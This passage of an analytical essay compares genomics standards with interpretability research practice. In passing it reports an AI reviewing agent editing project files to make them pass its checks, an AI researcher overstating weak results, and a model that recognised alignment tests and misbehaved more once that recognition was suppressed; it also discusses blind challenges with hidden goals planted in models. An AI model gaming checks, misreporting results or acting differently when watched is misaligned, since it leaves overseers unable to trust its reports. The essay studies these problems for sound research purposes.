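The remedy is to run the same method on randomised networks and see whether the real one does better. If it beats all $B$ randomised versions, the P value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. The paper also suggests more specific controls that need less compute, such as shuffling the labels, randomising only one part of the network, or using a partly trained copy, each of which rules out a different mistake. Mahale's random circuits came from a *trained* model, so they tested whether the search did better than picking connections at random, but not whether the same search would also find a plausible circuit in a network that had learned nothing.

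Random controls would probably not have settled the dispute over permutations, since both accounts described real patterns in trained networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the deeper problem as one where several incompatible explanations fit the same evidence equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them. The paper recommends that researchers then report all the explanations that fit, or find an experiment for which those explanations predict different results. It exempts exploratory work, which is sensible because a researcher looking for ideas shouldn't have to run 20 controls on each one.

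### Forums, laboratories and conferences

No single institution is responsible for noticing these problems. Much of the informal criticism takes place on the discussion site LessWrong, on social media and on chat servers. Lan and colleagues cite a LessWrong comment in which a researcher retested the IOI circuit with a different method, recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference and wasn't sure how to interpret the numbers. A result like that is too small for a paper, but anyone building on the circuit would want to know about it and could easily miss it.

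AI companies self-publish some of the most influential work. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to a series of posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021. Several of those researchers moved to Anthropic and published a similar series there. A company can publish this way as soon as it thinks the work is ready, without persuading an outside referee.

Academic NLP researchers had meanwhile built their own venues, including the BlackboxNLP workshop, which began in 2018, and an interpretability track at their main conference from 2020. The two communities overlapped less than they should have. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newer community often reinvented the NLP researchers' methods and repeated their debates, such as whether finding information in a model's activations shows that the model uses it.

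Conference referees provide an independent check, but they normally judge one paper at a time and stop once they have decided. The first two permutation papers both passed review at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The referees could reasonably have found each convincing, because the problem was in how the two papers' claims fitted together.

### A platform for continuous review

Lan and colleagues propose a website where review would continue after publication. Researchers could post replications, negative results, criticism and unfinished experiments, with the code attached. If a test kept exposing errors, someone could propose it as a guideline, and others could argue for or against it with evidence from the site. Guidelines would stay short and open to revision.

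The plan's most original part is tracking what each claim depends on. The system would link a claim to a particular graph, experiment or assumption, rather than to a whole paper as citations usually do. Suppose a researcher builds a safety monitor on the claim that these networks multiply matrices. The claim's page would link to the evidence for the multiplication. Stander's team, which failed to find the multiplication, could mark that link as disputed, and the system would alert the researcher. Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace long chains of links and estimate how likely each claim is to be true, with people checking the results.

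Getting people to take part is the obvious difficulty. Lan and colleagues had no users when they published the proposal, and planned to begin with surveys and workshops. They point to LessWrong as evidence that researchers will discuss each other's work without pay. But writing a comment takes much less effort than rerunning an experiment or mapping the assumptions behind a claim. A map missing half its links could also be misleading.

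This kind of checking currently earns little credit, so the proposal would give each user a public portfolio of reviews, replications and corrections, like the ones programmers have on GitHub. The portfolio would help only if employers and funders valued it, which a website can't ensure by itself. Having their names on reviews may also discourage junior researchers from criticising possible future employers. The proposal allows anonymous reviews, but a reviewer can't add one to a portfolio without giving up anonymity.

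Smaller projects already do some of this work. ARBOR, an open collaboration started by David Bau's laboratory, lets people post questions about reasoning models, find collaborators and share partial results. Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety studies. A dedicated replication group seems more reliable than an open collaboration for tedious checks, because it doesn't need many volunteers. But it can cover only a small share of the literature, so someone has to choose which papers to check.

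Guidelines also risk giving false assurance, as MIAME illustrated. Lan and colleagues' example guidelines are to back up correlations with interventions and to test on full datasets instead of selected cases. Stander's team did both, and their explanation was still incomplete. Requiring bootstrap results or random controls would catch other errors, but no checklist can ensure that someone has thought of the right alternative explanation.

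### Checking by machine

AI agents can now do some of the tedious work. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Code. It reads an interpretability study, reruns the code, tries to reproduce the results from the instructions, and tests whether the findings carry over to another model or new data. The team tried it on 30 projects, 20 produced by AI agents and ten by people. Half of the AI agents' projects were attempts to repeat known papers.

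MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts, who used the same checklists on the same projects, on more than 80% of the judgements. It caught 67 of the 87 problems the experts found and reported 51 others. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the agent could read the code but not run it, or could see only the written report. A human evaluation took 2.2 hours on average, while the agent usually needed less than 30 minutes for AI-generated projects and about an hour for human-made ones.

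Some of the problems were serious. In one attempt to repeat the IOI study, an AI researcher concluded that the results strongly supported its hypothesis, although its circuit had kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, meaning that the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. Another project reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it came from the first 20 examples; the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72. One human-written project was missing the code for two of its published experiments.

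Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this sounds worse than it is. The checks included minor faults such as repetitive code, a project failed a check if any one of three runs failed it, and AI agents produced most of the projects. Only one expert examined each project, and those experts also wrote the paper, so the 51 extra problems need independent confirmation. In early runs, the reviewing agent sometimes edited a project's files to make it pass. Stricter instructions and file restrictions mostly stopped this, but an automated reviewer shouldn't be able to change what it is reviewing.

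Rerunning code is most useful for catching careless or exaggerated work. It would have done little to settle the permutation dispute, because both teams' experiments could run perfectly and still leave the interpretation open. Testing a conclusion with different methods comes closer to settling such a dispute. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that proposes and tests its own explanations of models, then uses a separate agent to check whether they still hold when the method, dataset or model changes. This could make something like Mahale's test a routine part of research. The system will also produce many more claims, and an outside reviewer would still need to verify its checks.

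AI models are much less dependable at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, using 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result was barely distinguishable from luck. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Astra scored below chance, and two others scored close to chance.

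This doesn't contradict the findings on MechEvalAgent, because judging a proposal, which has no results to inspect, is harder than checking finished work. It does count against one of Lan and colleagues' suggestions, that a language model assess the reasoning behind each user's vote and give more weight to votes it rates as well argued. It would be safer to have the model rerun the code but not weight the votes.

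## Comparing the cases: which arrangements would help or hinder interpretability

The table sets the nine cases against the five questions from the opening section.

| Case | What it standardised | Who decided | How it spread | What persisted | Rigor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microarrays | A reporting checklist | A volunteer society | Journal rules | The checklist, as a model for other fields | More public data, but many results hard to repeat |
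| Bioconductor | Package checks, data classes, release dates | A core team and elected boards | Entry rules, courses | Core data classes | Catches broken code, can miss wrong statistics |
| Galaxy | Automatic records of each analysis | Project staff and volunteers | Free servers, tutorials | Settings from tutorials, probably | Methods easy to trace, old workflows often fail |
| Variant calling | A pipeline and truth sets | The Broad Institute; a consortium at NIST | Large projects, ready-made code | An old reference genome | Measurable errors, least so in difficult DNA |
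| Single-cell analysis | The order of steps, not the settings | Two developer teams | Defaults, file formats | A faulty fold-change formula | Same data, different gene lists |
| Gene-set enrichment | Pathway databases | Database and tool makers | Easy websites | The whole-genome background | A widespread error |
| Interpretability software | Names for model parts, ways to edit activations | A few maintainers | Free code, tutorials | GPT-2 small as the first model | Easier repetition, some silent bugs |
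| MIB | Tasks, data and scores | 23 researchers | A contest and leaderboard | Too early to tell | Comparable scores, few known answers |
| Circuit claims | Very little | Nobody in particular | Papers and forums | IOI as the test case | Slow correction |

Practices mostly spread because they saved people work, whether or not they were right. GATK's pipeline and the enrichment websites both caught on this way, with very different results. Rigor improved most clearly in variant calling, where a public test could show that a developer was wrong.

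This comparison is rough because we can't observe how genomics would have developed without a particular standard. Sequencing machines also improved at the same time as the benchmarks, so their effects are hard to separate. In addition, these are prominent cases, and standards that never caught on left less of a record.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Genomics researchers can check a variant caller's results with a different instrument. Interpretability researchers usually have no such check, though they have much better access to what they study. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight and activation in a network, which makes experiments unusually easy to repeat. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that neural networks should be easier to understand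 than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. These are good reasons to expect reliable measurements, but they don't help much when two explanations both fit the measurements, as happened with the permutation networks.

In this respect interpretability is more like enrichment analysis than variant calling. Researchers using enrichment analysis have no independent list of the pathways that really changed in a tissue, and a serious error became widespread in their work. The success of Genome in a Bottle (GIAB) is therefore the hardest part of the genomics record to copy. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) see the closest parallel in neuroscience, where it is also difficult to infer mechanisms from observations. They propose five principles for making these inferences more rigorous, and conclude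 that researchers need evidence from outside interpretability to show what a model's mechanisms reveal about the world.

Genomes are also stable, while developers replace their models within months. In *The Case for Model Science*, Biecek, Longo and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers lose interest in a model once another beats it, even if millions of people still use it. They want long studies of single models, and cite the neuroscientists who studied one patient with memory loss for over fifty years. Some findings do outlast the model they came from. The paper's example is induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. They remain relevant to much larger models, unlike the benchmarks that GPT-2 mastered in 2019.

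A saved copy of an open model is more stable than GIAB's living cells. But a thorough account of GPT-2 small may help little in understanding the models people now worry about.

The cases also differ in access to those models. In February 1996 the leaders and funders of the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read a complete human genome, met in Bermuda and agreed that sequencing centres would release any assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters automatically, preferably within 24 hours, and would send finished sequence to public databases immediately. These Bermuda principles made data public long before anyone had written a paper about it. They were easier to enforce than MIAME because they applied to a few large centres, and a few funders paid for most of the work. They did not cover all genomic data, and researchers who used microarrays often kept theirs private.

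Interpretability has no funder with that kind of power over the leading AI companies. Celera, the company that raced the public project to sequence the human genome, is a closer parallel. It could use the public data while letting outsiders use its own only on its terms. AI companies can likewise use open interpretability tools on models that nobody outside can inspect. Releasing those models would carry risks that releasing a reference genome did not, since a company can't recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it.

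Genomics has a more useful precedent for data that should not be made public. Archives such as NIH's dbGaP hold genetic data from patients, and researchers apply for access under set conditions. An AI company could let outside researchers rerun an important experiment on similar terms. The company would still control the computers and could withdraw access, so the terms would need to protect the researchers' right to publish an unwelcome result.

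AI agents make the largest difference for the future because they can already produce interpretability studies cheaply and rerun other people's, which MIAME's designers could not have counted on. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) tested an agent on six circuit analyses from the literature and found that its apparent agreement with the human experts hid problems, including that there was often no clear right answer. An agent may also have read the published analyses in training, so agreement could come partly from memory.

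*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a single AI model used to explain features can repeat the same systematic error across all of them. Human researchers also make mistakes, but less uniformly. The paper suggests that experts check a random share of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones the automated checks have flagged. For a million features, that would mean reading 50,000 explanations. A random sample of 400 would usually be enough to estimate the overall error rate to within 5 percentage points, because precision depends on the number of explanations read, not the share. Features that matter for safety are rare and would need a separate sample.

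When studies are easy to repeat, arrangements that run automatically become more attractive, and those that need an expert's attention for every study will struggle to keep up with the number of studies.

### Formats, entry review and releases

Common data formats let a new tool read old results, and in variant calling they also reduced lock-in. Interpretability needs similar formats. Barez and colleagues note that researchers may describe a circuit for the same behaviour in terms of attention heads, neurons or learned features, which makes the results hard to compare.

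Scores that measure similar things can also use different formulas. In the earlier example of MIB's formula, the logit difference was 3 in the full model, 0.6 with only the circuit intact and −3 with everything patched. The faithfulness was therefore 0.6. Barez and colleagues define a circuit's "sufficiency" as a plain ratio, which for the same circuit gives 0.6/3, or 0.2. Both are reasonable ways to measure how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves. A file that stored the three raw values would let anyone calculate either score.

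The main risk is that a format can tie researchers to one theory. A compulsory field for feature labels, for instance, would require them to treat features as the right unit of analysis. It would be safer to require only what almost any theory would need, such as the exact model version, the inputs, the activations that were changed, the values that replaced them and the raw outputs. Labels and explanations could be optional.

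Someone would also have to store these records. Biecek and colleagues propose catalogues that link each model to the models derived from it, so that a circuit or bias found in one model is also recorded for its descendants. This could save a lot of work, since Alibaba's Qwen family alone has more than 180,000 derivatives. But further training can change a circuit, so a catalogue should mark an inherited finding as untested until someone reruns the experiment on the derived model.

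Entry review works only if developers want to join the collection. Bioconductor could insist on tests and manuals because membership made a package compatible with many others. Its technical review still missed the statistical faults in clusterProfiler. An interpretability collection could add a check on results with little extra work, because researchers can build the test cases they need. An automated system could run each new circuit-finding tool on InterpBench's models, whose circuits are known, and on networks with random weights. It would return a tool to its developer before human review if the tool missed the known circuits or found equally convincing ones in the random networks. Developers would eventually tune their tools to pass, so the test models would have to change. Users might also mistake a pass for evidence that the tool works on large models.

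Stable releases would have helped when a change in Hugging Face's transformers library silently broke interpretability experiments. However, a six-month freeze like Bioconductor's would prevent researchers from studying a model released the month after. As a compromise, the maintainers of NNsight and TransformerLens could publish a tested combination of software versions two or three times a year, alongside a faster branch for new models. Authors could cite the combination by number. The maintainers would need to coordinate and keep a public list of the bugs later found in each frozen version.

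### Disclosure rules and recommended pipelines

MIAME spread because journals could reject papers that ignored it. Standards would be harder to enforce this way in interpretability. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes how most early mechanistic research appeared on blogs and forums. A conference can require code for the papers it accepts, but not for work posted on a company's blog.

A badly designed rule could also repeat MIAME's main weakness. Lan and colleagues built a small tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation of a circuit provides evidence on ten points, such as random controls. A toy account of the IOI circuit passed on eight and failed on two, including repeating the search with different random seeds. The tool can find omissions quickly, but it checks only the text, so a good description of a badly run experiment would pass.

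Lan and colleagues also give an invented example in which disclosing the code and model lets auditors find a problem that a perfect written description would not have revealed. The auditors rerun a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of symptoms, and they get similar plots. The study had scored each component by its effect on the probability of "urgent". When the auditors instead use the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several supposedly important components have no effect or an effect in the wrong direction.

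A disclosure rule could also require authors to show how much their result depends on their settings. Barez and colleagues suggest this measure:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{highest result} - \text{lowest result}}{\text{average result}}$$

If three settings give faithfulness scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the sensitivity is 0.6/0.6, or 1. An author who leaves out the worst setting can report 0.3/0.75, or 0.4. Testing more settings can therefore make an honest author look worse. The measure would work as a requirement only if a conference or benchmark fixed the list of settings in advance.

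Recommended pipelines are riskier because they prescribe a method. GATK's Best Practices gave laboratories corrections that many could not have designed themselves, and GIAB later let researchers test whether another caller did better. Without such a test, a recommended method can persist simply because it is already widely used.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the wrong measure slowed the team's research on SAEs in 2024. The team judged an SAE by how closely it rebuilt the original activations with a given number of active features. Scores improved, but nobody knew how much a smaller error mattered. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, its prediction that classifiers built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data turned out to be mostly false. An official pipeline built around the original measure could have spread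 the same mistake to many other groups.

Recommending ways to check a circuit is safer for now than recommending ways to find one. Barez and colleagues propose checking five things: whether importance scores match the measured effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether it is stable, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use the explanation. They acknowledge that the cutoffs may be arbitrary and that the full set of tests may require too much computation for large studies. Making all five compulsory would favour companies with the most computing power. A narrow recommendation would be easier to justify. For example, there is some experimental support for replacing missing activations with values from real inputs instead of zeros.

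### Blind challenges and rotating test sets

Blind challenges prevent contestants from tuning their methods to the answers, but someone has to know the answers, and in interpretability the organisers usually have to plant them. Google DeepMind describes an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which one group trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who didn't know the goal, tried to discover it. Different teams used different techniques, which made it possible to compare the techniques.

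This is probably the best available equivalent of the precisionFDA contests. The question is practical and has a known answer, and entrants can compete using simple methods such as questioning the model. But a goal that researchers planted may be easier to find than one that developed during normal training, and a team can find the goal without understanding how the model pursues it. Google DeepMind warns of a similar problem with any substitute task. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well and still miss a model that lies more carefully.

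The organisers of a useful contest would plant several kinds of behaviour in models, include some models with nothing hidden, require working code that runs within a computing limit, and not enter the contest themselves. Without the models that have nothing hidden, a method that always reports a sinister goal could get a perfect score.

Once a contest has revealed its hidden answers, the next one needs a new test set. Making one should be much easier in interpretability than in genomics, because organisers can train new models and generate new prompts for every round. But scores from different rounds may not be comparable, since one year's models may be easier to interpret than the next year's. Organisers could measure the change in difficulty by rerunning a few old methods on each new set, much as the precisionFDA organisers rescored earlier entries on a newer truth set. To do this, they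 would need entrants to leave code that still works.

Rotation can also be wasteful. Biecek and colleagues describe a "benchmark treadmill" in which researchers master a test, abandon it and lose most of what they learned. Organisers could reduce this waste by publishing the hidden answers after each round, with an analysis of where and why the best methods failed.

### Owners, maintainers and retirement

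The owner of a benchmark decides which tasks count and when to change the scoring. NIST was a suitable host for GIAB because it doesn't sell variant callers. MIB has no comparable host, and two organisers of its 2025 contest co-wrote an entry. In a small field, barring everyone with a stake in the results might exclude nearly everyone who understands the methods. A more realistic rule would let competitors design tasks but give the hidden answers to people who have no entry in that round. Even a neutral owner can be slow or out of touch, so contributors also need a way to challenge its decisions.

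Funded maintenance pays for work that rarely produces a paper, such as answering users' questions and repairing code after an update. Bioconductor shows that even an excellent project can run short of money between grants, and TransformerLens has depended on one main maintainer at a time. Interpretability would need multi-year grants, a reserve to cover gaps between them, and at least two people who can run each important service. Steady funding could also do harm by keeping a popular tool going after a better one appears. Funders could reduce this risk by judging a tool on how well it works with other tools and how quickly its team fixes errors, as well as how many users it has.

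Shared platforms need rules for retiring old methods. Scanpy still has a faulty default years after a user reported it, while DAVID took offline an old version that thousands of published analyses relied on. Under a good rule, maintainers would remove an outdated method from defaults and tutorials, explain why, and keep an archived copy that still runs.

It should also specify which use of the method is outdated. Google DeepMind found SAEs disappointing for several tasks where researchers already knew what they were looking for, but still considers them powerful for discovering things nobody expected. Retiring SAEs altogether after the poor classifier results would have discarded a useful tool. Nobody currently has the authority to retire most interpretability methods, so the maintainers of the main libraries would have to agree to do it.

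### Companies, universities and public bodies

AI companies have the strongest models, the most computing power and many of the experienced researchers. They can also do work that outsiders can't. Google DeepMind describes how Anthropic's alignment tests of its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model found no misbehaviour, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers weakened this recognition by altering the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The result is valuable, but nobody outside the company can repeat it without Anthropic's permission.

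Companies also influence what the wider field works on. Potts wrote his essay for a 2025 meeting that Anthropic and Goodfire, an interpretability company, organised for academic and industry researchers to discuss the next five years of interpretability. This was not improper, but a company has an interest in which tests outsiders accept as evidence that its models are safe, so it should not control those tests alone.

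Universities are more independent of the companies and already run some of the field's shared services, but they rely on temporary grants and on students who leave. Public bodies can offer more continuity and could make openness a condition of funding, as the genome project's funders did. However, they are exposed to politics. A US government shutdown, for example, affected Bioconductor's Windows builds. Government pay may also make it hard to hire people who understand the latest models.

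The genomics cases support dividing these jobs among different organisations. A public body could own the benchmarks and keep the answers secret, while universities and nonprofits maintain the software under open licences. Companies could contribute models, data and staff time. Open licences matter because they let someone else continue a project if its owner loses interest or imposes bad terms.

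### Standards now or later

The argument for starting early is that agreement becomes harder as the literature grows. Lan and colleagues argue that delay could leave interpretability too large and varied to organise. They answer the objection that the field changes too fast by saying that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last even as particular tools disappear. They also say that nobody should rely on an auditing system until people have tested and refined it. Barez and colleagues likewise consider standard evaluation necessary for cumulative science. The two papers share three authors, so they are not independent support for this view.

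Potts would rather the field stay as "creative, chaotic" as it has been, though he also wants deeper theory and more practical successes. Others think the field lacks even an adequate set of basic ideas, which is what people usually mean by calling it "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of science, in which researchers in a new field first disagree about basic concepts, then settle on a shared framework, or paradigm, and use it until the problems it can't solve force a change.

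Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability inherited a paradigm from computational neuroscience, including the idea that networks represent things in patterns spread across many neurons. He describes two waves of research. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, it was an achievement just to show that a network contained parts people could understand, but researchers had difficulty with neurons that had several unrelated roles. In the second, from about 2022, they turned to methods such as SAEs. Sharkey thinks this wave is now in crisis too.

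Sharkey's history may be the best argument against fixing concepts early. A standard written in 2018 might have required researchers to report what each neuron means, and one written in 2024 might have required SAE features. Sharkey discusses a newer approach that divides up a model's weights instead of its activations and treats mechanisms, not features, as the basic unit. In a reply, the researcher Adam Shai points out that people still use words like "feature" and "circuit" loosely, and argues that some looseness is reasonable at this stage.

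Sharkey accepts that the field could look pre-paradigmatic when seen as part of machine learning, but doubts that the question matters much in practice. For standards, it is more useful to ask whether a particular rule depends on an unsettled concept. Authors can be required to publish their prompts and code without relying on one, whereas a rule that explanations must consist of labelled features does rely on one. MIAME lasted partly because it left the choice of analysis method open.

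Researchers also disagree about what interpretability is for, which affects what a benchmark should reward. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his Google DeepMind team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses tasks connected to AI safety, tries simple methods first and judges ideas by whether they help. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, no method, including SAEs, beat one that used a pattern derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

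Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work. A fix that nobody understands may stop working on future models without warning. Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers should start with weaker tests and gradually tighten them. His team recently trained special models whose circuits need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as IOI. The IOI circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. The comparison is imperfect because Gao's team built new models instead of explaining an existing one.

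One critic replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a more modest version of the goal would be hard to distinguish from pragmatic research. On the other side, *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that when researchers pursue both understanding and practical results, they end up judging the work by its practical results. Interpretability methods then have to beat simpler techniques that need fewer resources, and researchers drop work that mainly produces understanding.

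A single leaderboard would effectively settle this dispute through its choice of score. If it rewarded only success on practical tasks, a method that explained a model well but didn't yet improve anything would look like a failure. Rewarding only faithful circuits could repeat the SAE experience, with scores improving while nobody knows how much the improvement matters. Separate scores would let each programme show progress by its own standards, and a few shared tasks, such as finding a planted goal, would help researchers see when understanding has practical benefits.

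Gao also identifies an incentive problem. A circuit that passes a stricter test may look no more impressive than an older one that passed a weaker test, so researchers have little reason to do the extra work. Numbered benchmark releases could make the difference visible, with each release setting a harder test and rescoring the old circuits. GIAB grew similarly, from the easier parts of the genome to the difficult ones. The parallel is not exact, because GIAB's early scores stayed valid for the regions they covered, whereas a circuit that passes a weak test and fails a stricter one may have been the wrong explanation all along.
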